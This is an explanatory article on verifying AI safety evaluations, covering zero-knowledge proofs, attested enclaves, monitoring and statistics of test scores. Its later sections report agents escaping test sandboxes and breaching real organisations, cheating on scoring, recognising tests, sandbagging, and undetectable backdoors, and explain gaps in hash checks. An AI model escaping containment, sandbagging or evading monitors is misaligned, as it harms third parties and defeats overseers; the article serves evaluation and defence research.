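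At FlashProve's speed, a test of 500 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes to prove, after a one-off preparation of 39 minutes. The proofs would fill 9.4 gigabytes. Checking them at 17 seconds each would take 2.4 hours, longer than generating them. The proving time, checking time and storage look acceptable for an occasional safety test.

The main obstacle now is that these systems can handle only some kinds of test. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for long reasoning or for an agent working with tools. Sable handles 16,384 tokens, in 398 seconds. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. FlashProve can also check a whole reply, but Solberg, whose system competes with it, points out that this optional check uses a looser criterion. Scoring adds work if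 another AI model grades the answers, because either the prover has to prove that model's work too, or the verifier has to read and grade the answers itself.

### The proved model and the served model

Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of additions or the number of requests in a batch. A proof needs an exact function, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

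The replacement often chooses different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that in Anthropic's tests, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Even a low rate of disagreement per token is enough to cause this. According to Solberg, FlashProve's model disagreed with the 16-bit original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 attempts.

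This undermines South and colleagues' plan to answer first and prove later. An honest provider that serves the floating-point model would fail many challenges, so it has to serve the whole-number version to users as well. Otherwise, the proved score belongs to a closely related model rather than the one in use, as with the quantised model in the Cambridge design. The two versions may still score similarly. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg measured differences of at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is good evidence about the average ability of an honest provider's model, but not about rare dangerous answers.

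### Proving only a sample

Checking random parts of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few of them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The revealed parts include some of the weights, though, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

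*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves only a sample of layers, and reports one run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If a provider falsifies one of L layers and the verifier samples k of them, the verifier catches the fraud with probability k/L. Sampling 8 of 80 layers gives a 10% chance of catching a single falsified answer, but a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. Someone other than the provider has to draw the sample, because the provider could keep redrawing until the sample missed the false layer.

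### What replaces trust in the chip

| What has to hold for the score to be genuine | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, firmware and the vendor's signing keys | Yes | No |
| Physical security of the machine that runs the test | Yes | No |
| Secrecy of the numbers used to set up the system | No | In some systems |
| Correct translation of the model into equations | No | Yes |
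| Correct checking software | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the largest gain for an evaluation. A provider that hosts its own test cannot prove a false score by physically attacking the processor. The verifier still needs its own trustworthy computer.

Some systems require trust in a setup ceremony instead of a chip maker. In the ceremony, participants generate public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all the secrets could break the system. The ceremony that ezkl relies on has many contributors and remains secure if at least one of them destroyed their share. FlashProve and Sable use hash-based commitments, which need no secret setup.

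Implementation errors are harder to exclude. FlashProve's developers proved its security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. But Help Net Security reports that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions, and the team does not promise that they match. A bug in the verifier could make it accept a false score, and a bug in the prover could leak the weights in a proof that passes every check. Infobae also reports that the time FlashProve takes to make a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version.

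Soundness and secrecy need separate assessment. Sable's proofs, for example, are sound but not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. At one proof per question, 40 tests of 500 questions each would produce that many.

### Why a proof is not a double-blind test

South and colleagues suggest that a private benchmark could work if the provider publishes only a hash of the questions. This hides the questions from the public but not from the provider, which needs them to compute the proof. More generally, whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof has to handle all the private inputs, as Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues state in *Confidential Computing Proofs*. If the evaluator made the proof, it would see the model's weights, and a neutral third party would see both the weights and the questions.

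The two sides can avoid part of the problem by acting in a fixed order. The provider commits to its weights and settings, and the evaluator publishes a hash of its questions. The evaluator then reveals the questions, and the provider proves that its answers came from the committed model. This prevents the provider from training on the questions before the test, although it could refuse to continue after reading them. Because the provider sees the questions, the evaluator has to retire them afterwards, which is a significant loss if the test took a lot of work to build. The method is also unsuitable for dangerous material.

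*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes close to this arrangement, with a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor picks. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens and 13 billion parameters. This is an estimate for a real model, calculated by adding separate timings of individual operations on artificial data.

### Computing on hidden data

To keep the questions from the provider, the parties need a method that computes on data nobody can read. In secure multi-party computation, they can split each secret number between two servers, so that w = w₁ + w₂ and x = x₁ + x₂, modulo p. The servers can add numbers without communicating, but a product expands to

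wx = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂.

The two middle terms combine shares from different servers, so the servers must exchange masked messages. A language model needs these exchanges in every layer, and its non-linear functions need many more. Secrecy also fails if the two servers collude.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine for the computation. The evaluator encrypts its questions, the provider runs the model on the encrypted data, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. For addition, the encryption has the property

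Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b) = Enc(a + b),

where ⊕ is an operation that the provider can perform without the key. Multiplication is possible too but much slower. Each encrypted number is also far larger than the original, and the random noise that protects it grows until the provider has to run an expensive refresh.

Neither homomorphic encryption nor multi-party computation proves to the public that the score is genuine. With homomorphic encryption, the provider could run a different model on the encrypted questions. Stronger multi-party protocols can detect cheating by a participant, but a regulator who took no part still has to trust the participants. South and colleagues raise this objection to both methods. A double-blind test with a publicly verifiable score would need a proof as well as the hidden computation, which would require more computing.

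Pal and colleagues argue that secrecy can reduce the work of checking. For example, a provider that cannot read its inputs cannot distinguish a planted question with a known answer from a real one. Such spot checks are better suited to an evaluator that wants to catch a careless substitution than to a regulator that needs proof of a single score.

### Attested hardware as a substitute

Russinovich and colleagues (2024) propose that an enclave's attestation can replace a zero-knowledge proof, and call the result a Confidential Computing Proof. The enclave starts with a public claim in its memory, for example that the model with commitment c scores at least 90% on the test with a certain hash. The host then supplies the secret weights and questions. The program checks the claim and requests a signature from the chip only if the claim is true. Because the chip measures the program and the claim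 before the weights and questions arrive, the signed report contains nothing about them.

Enclaves have much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. The article puts the overhead of recent enclaves below 10%, and an AMD report takes up about 640 bytes, which a laptop can check in 13 milliseconds. Enclaves also run existing software without translating it into equations. Most usefully for a double-blind test, an enclave can take secrets from both sides.

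The drawback is that soundness depends on the hardware again. All six authors work for Microsoft, which rents out enclaves, but they acknowledge this drawback and list physical attacks among the risks. They also point to accidental errors. If a stray particle flips a bit during the run, an enclave may sign a false result, while a zero-knowledge proof would fail its check. TEE.fail made the difference more serious a year later, because a stolen signing key casts doubt on a machine's older reports, whereas a processor flaw does not invalidate an old zero-knowledge proof.

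The better choice depends on which adversary matters more. Attested hardware suits a test with secret questions run on a neutral host's machine. A zero-knowledge proof is stronger when a provider makes a public claim about its own model on its own computers. Russinovich and colleagues mention that a prover could make a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. With this combination, a host that broke into the enclave during an evaluation could steal the questions and the weights but could not forge the score.

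## The model under test as an adversary

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs treat the model as a file that someone might steal, swap or misreport. But a model working as an agent with tools can interfere with its own test. It may reach systems outside the test environment, or recognise the test and behave differently from normal use. The threat model then has to state which tools the model has, what they can reach, and what the model can learn about its surroundings.

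A model can be an adversary in this sense without having a hidden plan. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues argue in *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) that training, prompts or badly designed rewards can make a model behave differently in tests than in normal use, even if it has no stable goal.

### Containing the model

An enclave stops outsiders from looking in, but only network and tool rules restrict what the model can do. These rules list the addresses the model's programs may contact, the files they may change and the commands they may run. Designers can put the rules in the measured software, so the provider and the evaluator can both check them before the test. The rules would restrict the model just as well on an ordinary computer.

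A model that only answers prompts, as in the Gemini pilot, has few ways to act on the outside world. Cybersecurity tests deliberately give agents far more freedom, and in July 2026 three organisations discovered that agents had exceeded the intended scope of a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke through a barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a barrier that was missing by mistake, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a connection that the institute had left open on purpose.

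| Organisation | Boundary it assumed | Assumption that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | A shared software service, reachable from inside the sandboxes, was secure | Agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access, as the prompt told the model | Someone had configured the machines correctly | In six of 141,006 reviewed runs, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations |
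| UK AISI | Agents would use their internet access to download tools | Agents would leave real people and organisations alone | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs; the institute found no resulting harm |

Enclaves with the same connections would not have prevented any of these incidents. The boundary also has to include every service the model can reach. In OpenAI's case, the agents' sandboxes had no internet access of their own, but the shared service they could reach did.

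Impossible tasks seem to have made agents' overstepping worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI cautions that this only partly explains the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

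The OpenAI incident would also have made an attested score unreliable. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had found it. An enclave running that program would have issued a pass with a valid signature, but the pass would have been weak evidence that the model could do the task.

### Watching a test that nobody may read

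Both OpenAI and UK AISI concluded that they needed better monitoring while a test runs. OpenAI has programs that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but they did not run on the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It now requires this monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

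Monitoring the model's reasoning conflicts with secrecy in a double-blind test, because a provider that reads the reasoning will usually learn the evaluator's questions. The monitor could run inside the enclave and release only an alert from a short list, but then nobody outside could check the transcript to see whether the alert was false. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. With a sealed enclave, they would have to pause after every severe alert unless the parties had appointed a reviewer they both trusted to read the transcript.

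The host can still watch network traffic when the machine's memory is encrypted, and it can cut the connection. Cutting the connection would let a malicious host sabotage a test, but it is useful when the model is the threat. UK AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and it stopped the runs within about an hour. However, its agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July, three days before the alert, so watching traffic alone may be too slow.

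### Would a changed hash stop the run?

*Double Blind Evals* speculates that attestation could help contain highly capable models, because if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that runs the test), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the run would stop immediately. The system the paper describes, however, would not work that way.

That system measures software only as it loads, so a later change does not alter the hash. The paper warns that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that gained the same access could do so too. The parties upload the weights and the test code after receiving the signed hash, so the hash covers neither. Nothing in the system as described compares the running software with the measured version or halts the run if they differ.

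Hashing the whole machine continuously would not solve the problem either, because memory changes all the time in normal operation. An agent also has to write files in its sandbox to do its task, so a system that stopped at every change would end the test almost at once. The designers first have to separate the parts that must stay fixed, such as the weights, harness, scoring code and network rules, from the model's working space. They would then need to add four things:

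1. A record of what arrives after loading. The measured software hashes the weights, test code and settings before the run starts. Some processors have a register for such additions, which software can extend but not rewind: r_new = H(r_old ‖ h(x)). The register records only what the software reports to it.
2. Write protection. The model's tools run in a separate sandbox that has no permission to change the fixed parts.
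3. Repeated checks. A monitor that the model cannot reach hashes the fixed parts again during the run.
4. A way to stop. The monitor can end the run or withhold the final signature.

Repeated checks can miss a brief change. If the monitor checks every T seconds, and the model makes a change at a random moment and reverses it d seconds later (with d < T), the chance of detection is d/T. Checks ten minutes apart therefore have a 5% chance of detecting a change that lasts 30 seconds. Checking more often takes more time, and hashing even the 15-gigabyte model in the PAL\*M experiments was slow enough to delay an answer noticeably. Write protection is therefore the more important addition, and the checks serve as a backup.

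All four additions together would not have stopped the models in the Anthropic and UK AISI incidents, because those models used connections that were already open and did not need to alter their harness. OpenAI's agents exploited a service outside their sandboxes, and a hash of the sandbox would not have covered that service.

### How well models recognise tests

A model can also undermine a test without leaving its environment. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from normal use, and researchers usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking which of the two it came from. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model, and averaged the answers:

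P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ,

where vₖ is 1 if the model answers "evaluation" to question k and 0 if it answers "deployment". They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. So even in a double-blind test, where hiding the questions stops a provider from training on them, the model may recognise from their style that they are test questions.

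The exact figures warrant care because the real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble a provider's actual traffic. Among real conversations, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. The method also assumes honest answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption, and a model that hides its abilities could hide this one too.

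Open-weight models do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, and 24 beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Some of this ability was only recognition of format, since the best score fell to 0.622 on prompts in which a benchmark-like format no longer indicated a test.

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Even when reasoning is readable, the lack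 of any mention is only weak evidence that a model did not recognise a test, since it may do so without writing about it.

Souly and colleagues also separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. Their improved simulation made ordinary coding tasks hard to distinguish from real use, with the best model right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable because the tasks were unusually sensitive. The test still represents how the model would behave in real use if the same task would also make it suspicious there. But a model that sabotages only when confident that nobody will catch it could pass the test, and Souly and colleagues list this among the limits of their finding of no sabotage.

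### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning about tests give stronger evidence that this reasoning affects its behavior than a correlation between the two does. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often the models acted covertly.

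*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found only a correlation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and a share a of episodes aroused it, the test would report an unsafe rate of

24% × a + 39% × (1 − a).

With a = 50%, the test would measure a rate of 31.5%, while the rate among unsuspecting models would be 39%. But the hazards may also have been more obvious in the episodes where models suspected a test, which would itself make refusal more likely. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then carried out the instruction.

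Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of requests, framed as either real or hypothetical. It flatly refused 16.5% of the real ones and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. In a wider test of harmful requests with 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. These results fit poorly with the paper's general claim that benchmark scores overstate safety. They suggest that scores can also understate it, depending on what the model takes the test to be.

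The Anthropic incidents are an example of the second kind of error. The prompt said the environment was a simulation, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of it. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. An internal research model stopped when it recognised its target was real, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

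### What an agent can find out from inside

An agent with tools can look for further evidence of a test. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out where it was. It identified the institute, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of research projects. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. AISI points out that an empty environment can itself suggest a test, so removing everything may not help.

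An enclave could be another clue that the model is being tested. Programs inside an enclave can usually request an attestation report, so an agent that can do this might learn which evaluation software is running. If the provider serves customers from ordinary machines, the enclave alone would distinguish the test from normal use. The designers can block the agent from requesting reports, but running the public service in the same kind of enclave would remove the difference.

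Aonzo and colleagues compare this problem with malware analysis. Analysts run suspicious programs in sandboxes, so malware authors make their programs look for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. Analysts then hide those signs, and malware authors find new ones. Neither side has won in decades. The comparison is weakened by the fact that malware authors build in evasion on purpose, while the evidence for similar behaviour in AI agents comes mostly from controlled experiments. Aonzo and colleagues call that evidence preliminary and say they do not regard agents as malware. Their recommendations are still useful for secure evaluations, though each raises a difficulty there.

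| Recommendation | Difficulty in a secure evaluation |
|---|---|
| List what the agent can observe and what it could gain by behaving differently | The list has to include signs of the enclave itself |
| Repeat the test with different tools, logging and delays, and report the worst result | Both parties have to approve each version, and every run releases more information |
| Use realistic services but block irreversible actions | The services have to fit inside the enclave, or the network rules have to admit them |
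| Watch for attempts to examine the environment, and limit them | The monitor's alerts must not reveal the questions |
| Repeat audits at unpredictable times after release | Someone has to verify that the model in use is the one that was tested |

Testing several versions looks especially worthwhile after the OpenAI incident. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A score from one harness may therefore be a poor guide to how the same weights behave in another.

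### Deliberate underperformance

A model may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Aonzo and colleagues compare such a model to a student who fails on purpose because a good mark would bring harder exams. A low score could help the model or its provider avoid stricter safeguards.

Attestation cannot detect this. Suppose that a model M can solve a task but behaves as follows:

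M(x) = a wrong answer if x looks like a test, and the right answer otherwise.

The enclave loads M, runs the agreed test T and signs h(M), h(T) and the low score R. Every signed value is correct, because the right model ran and gave those answers. A model that lacked the ability would produce an equally valid report, so

P(V | unable) / P(V | withholding) = 1,

where V is again the event that the report verifies. Checking the signature therefore leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, since it proves that the committed weights produce the wrong answers. Neither method can show whether the behaviour arose by accident or the provider trained it into the model.

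To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators need other evidence about the model. They could change the setting and see whether the score rises, or use probes and steering inside the enclave to look for knowledge that the answers do not show. Attestation becomes useful if the ability appears later. If a model with the same hash solves the task for a customer who has a signed record of the answer, the provider cannot claim that the evaluator tested a different model.

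## From an attested score to a claim that a model is safe

Suppose an enclave sends a model 500 requests for harmful help, finds no harmful answers, and signs that score together with hashes of the model, the test and the settings. The provider then announces that independent testing has shown its model to be safe. That announcement depends on a series of claims beginning with the signed score, and attestation directly supports only the first few.

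| Claim | What it needs besides a valid attestation |
|---|---|
| This code ran | Sound hardware, and someone who has read the code behind the hash |
| It ran on this model | A way to compare the tested hash with the model that customers use |
| The model gave no harmful answers | A grader that recognises harmful answers |
| It rarely gives harmful answers to prompts like these | Independent, randomly chosen prompts, and a count of every run |
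| It rarely gives harmful answers in use | Prompts that resemble real requests, and a system that has not changed since the test |
| The model is safe | Evidence about other dangers, about deception by the provider, and about how the company runs its models |

An enclave can prove which grading program ran, but the program's verdicts may still be wrong. If the program misses one harmful answer in five, a true failure rate of 0.75% is measured as 0.6%. Other scoring choices can distort the score more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how scaffolds, the programs that let a model plan and use tools, affect safety scores. It found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. One of its analyses covered 384 combinations of nine such choices.

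### How much 500 clean answers can show

Let p be the share of prompts of this kind on which the model fails. If the prompts are independent random draws, the chance of no failures in 500 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

Statisticians call this value a 95% upper limit, because at any higher failure rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For n clean answers, the limit is about 3/n.

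In 10 million similar requests, a failure rate of 0.6% means about 60,000 harmful answers. The true number may be zero, but 500 prompts are too few to show that. To lower the upper limit to 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean answers. Clean answers to all 12,000 of AILuminate's private prompts in one language would lower it only to about 2,500.

A short test can miss failures that occur at the low rates measured in some models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested seven Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models on 3,200 medical scenarios, five times each. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a major departure from recommended practice in 0.49% of its answers. A model with that rate would have about a 9% chance of answering 500 independent prompts without a major departure.

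The five runs of each scenario were not independent, since a model that misjudges a scenario once is likely to do so again. The researchers therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios instead of single answers, which gave a range of 0.29% to 0.72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Treating all 16,000 answers as independent would have given a range about half as wide, roughly 0.38% to 0.60%. The 16,000 answers provided about as much information on the failure rate as 4,000 independent ones would have.

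The same problem could affect the imagined test. If its 500 prompts were 100 requests in five phrasings each, and the phrasings always succeeded or failed together, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.6%. A model that passes the whole test could also be weak in one area. *Double Blind Evals* names five areas of hazard that the prompts in the Gemini pilot covered. If the imagined test had 100 prompts in each, a model could pass them all and still fail on 3% of requests about cyberattacks.

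### The best of many runs

The 0.6% limit also assumes that the provider made only one attempt. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, so that a typical run has five failures. The chance of a clean run is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If the provider runs the test 27 times with fresh prompts, the chance of at least one clean run is

1 − (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)²⁷ ≈ 16%.

The provider can then publish the clean run without disclosing the other 26. The signature on the published score is genuine, and every hash is correct. With about 105 runs, the provider would have an even chance of getting at least one clean run.

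In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 27 private variants tested on Chatbot Arena to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's ranking of models that handle images brought the total to 43. Providers could keep the results private and publish only the score of the variant they preferred.

Meta's variants were different models, so the highest score would have reflected both quality and luck. To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

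LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It says the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as users cast new votes. LMArena also objects that the size of the gain that Singh and colleagues simulated depended on an arbitrary choice of how much variants differ. Their paper does give inconsistent figures for this gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena ran the ranking and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in it.

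The margin of error is a weak defence, because a provider that keeps trying is exploiting random variation. The argument about new votes is better, because a live ranking keeps collecting evidence after the provider has chosen its model, and a lucky score moves back towards the true one. The April 2026 policy of Arena, as the site is now called, reflects this. Providers may still test several variants in private, but Arena marks the score of a model they release afterwards as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

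A one-off attested test has no such correction, so the evaluator has to add one by retesting the chosen model on unused prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 27 runs is clean and the retest is clean too is about 0.1%.

### Registering every run in advance

Relying parties can correct for repeated attempts if they know how many there were. With 27 runs, they would look for the failure rate at which even the best run has only a 5% chance of being clean:

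1 − (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰)²⁷ = 5%, so p ≈ 1.2%.

The upper limit therefore rises from about 60,000 harmful answers in 10 million to about 125,000. The published score is still evidence, but it is much weaker than it seems when the provider hides the other 26 runs.

A public register would reveal how many runs took place. Before each run, the parties would add a numbered entry to a log, containing hashes of the model, test and settings, along with the grading rule, the passing score and a rule for runs that stop early. The enclave would include the entry's number in its signed result, so an entry without a matching result would indicate a missing run. If the provider wants to hide how many variants it is developing, the log could show only a cryptographic commitment to each entry until the model's release.

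The register is easier to enforce when the questions are secret, because the evaluator can withhold the decryption key until it sees an entry for the run. The provider then cannot run the test unrecorded. If the questions are public, the provider can try them on its own computers as often as it likes and register a run only when it expects to pass.

Researchers in other fields use preregistration to distinguish predictions from explanations they thought of after seeing the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how this can work for AI models. It tested 14 existing models, registered its full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied the protocol to six models released later. The registration included rules for which future models would count, so the researchers could not pick convenient ones afterwards.

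*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI research venues do not require it. According to *Reproducibility*, researchers in other fields report that preregistration brings more stress and longer projects, but they recommend it overall. For AI, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a protocol called Prep-eval, which was still under review.

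Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, a company should state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it also has to say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the imagined test, the provider would have to declare beforehand how many harmful answers would count as a failure, so it could not decide after seeing three that three was acceptable.

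### From test prompts to real requests

A low failure rate on the test's prompts does not by itself mean a low rate in use. If requests of type i make up a share sᵢ of real use and the model fails on a share pᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

r = Σ sᵢpᵢ.

The test gives evidence about pᵢ only for the types of request it includes. Suppose it consists of single questions, but 10% of real requests come late in long conversations, where the model fails 2% of the time. Those conversations alone would produce 20,000 failures in 10 million requests, and the test would detect none of them.

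The estimate can also be too high. The figure of 60,000 harmful answers applies to 10 million requests like those in the test, and most people never ask for help with a weapon. If only one request in a thousand is like those in the test, 10 million ordinary requests would produce at most about 60 harmful answers of this kind. To work out r, the evaluator needs to know what people ask, and usually only the provider has those records.

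An average failure rate is least useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because attackers do not choose requests at random. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and can then share the wording that worked. To assess this risk, evaluators have to search for failures as an attacker would, which is called red-teaming.

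The prompts may also be too easy. A model can refuse 500 blunt requests and still answer the same requests when someone disguises them as fiction or splits them into harmless-looking steps. In describing a joint exercise in which several national institutes tested AI agents, UK AISI says earlier exercises had found that small changes in method had large effects. A clean score may therefore depend on details that the test's writers didn't think were important.

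Keeping the questions secret does not stop a provider from training on similar ones. It can train a model on AILuminate's public prompts and on many more generated in the same style. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result does not apply to its live ranking, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model. The imagined test also has fixed questions marked by a language model, so the experiment is a close match for it.

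Practising on similar prompts may teach the model to refuse harmful requests in general, so it is not necessarily cheating. An evaluator could check whether it has by adding prompts that other people wrote in a different style. If the model fails much more often on those, it has mostly learned the style of the test.

### Changes after the test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that make an audit out of date even though the model's weights stay the same. A provider may rewrite the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), connect a new tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can change how often harmful answers reach users without changing the hash of the weights. Fine-tuning does change the hash, but nobody will notice unless they compare the new hash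 with the old one.

It is hard to predict how much an update will matter. In the medical study, moderate departures from recommended practice fell from 14.6% of answers for Gemini 3 Flash to 9.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Major departures fell from 0.79% to 0.49%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so their true rate may not have changed. In this case, the old score would have substantially overstated the new model's rate of moderate departures, an error on the side of caution.

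Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. It would lapse or be downgraded when one of these changed materially. Attestation could automate part of this by reporting every changed hash, but fixing a typo in the system prompt changes a hash as completely as removing a filter does. Someone still has to decide which changes require a new test, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold.

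### A backdoor that testing cannot find

A dishonest provider could build a model that passes every test but misbehaves when the input contains a secret trigger. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

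Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Honest training produces a classifier h. The dishonest procedure produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input x and alter it slightly into an input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

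| What the tester can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to inputs of its choice (black-box) | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| All the weights and the training data (white-box) | Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even in the worst case |
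| All the weights and the training data (white-box) | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common simple building block | Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard |

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. It treats one part of every input as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ:

h̃(m, σ) = the provider's chosen answer if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(m, σ) otherwise.

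Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature. If a random string passed as valid with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a test of 10 million random prompts would trigger the backdoor with probability of about 3 × 10⁻³². The backdoored and honest models would therefore get the same clean score, so the score would not help the evaluator tell which one had been tested. An enclave would sign the correct hash of the backdoored model.

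In the white-box constructions, the provider follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof of correct training would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered where those numbers came from. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts one of these constructions into practice.

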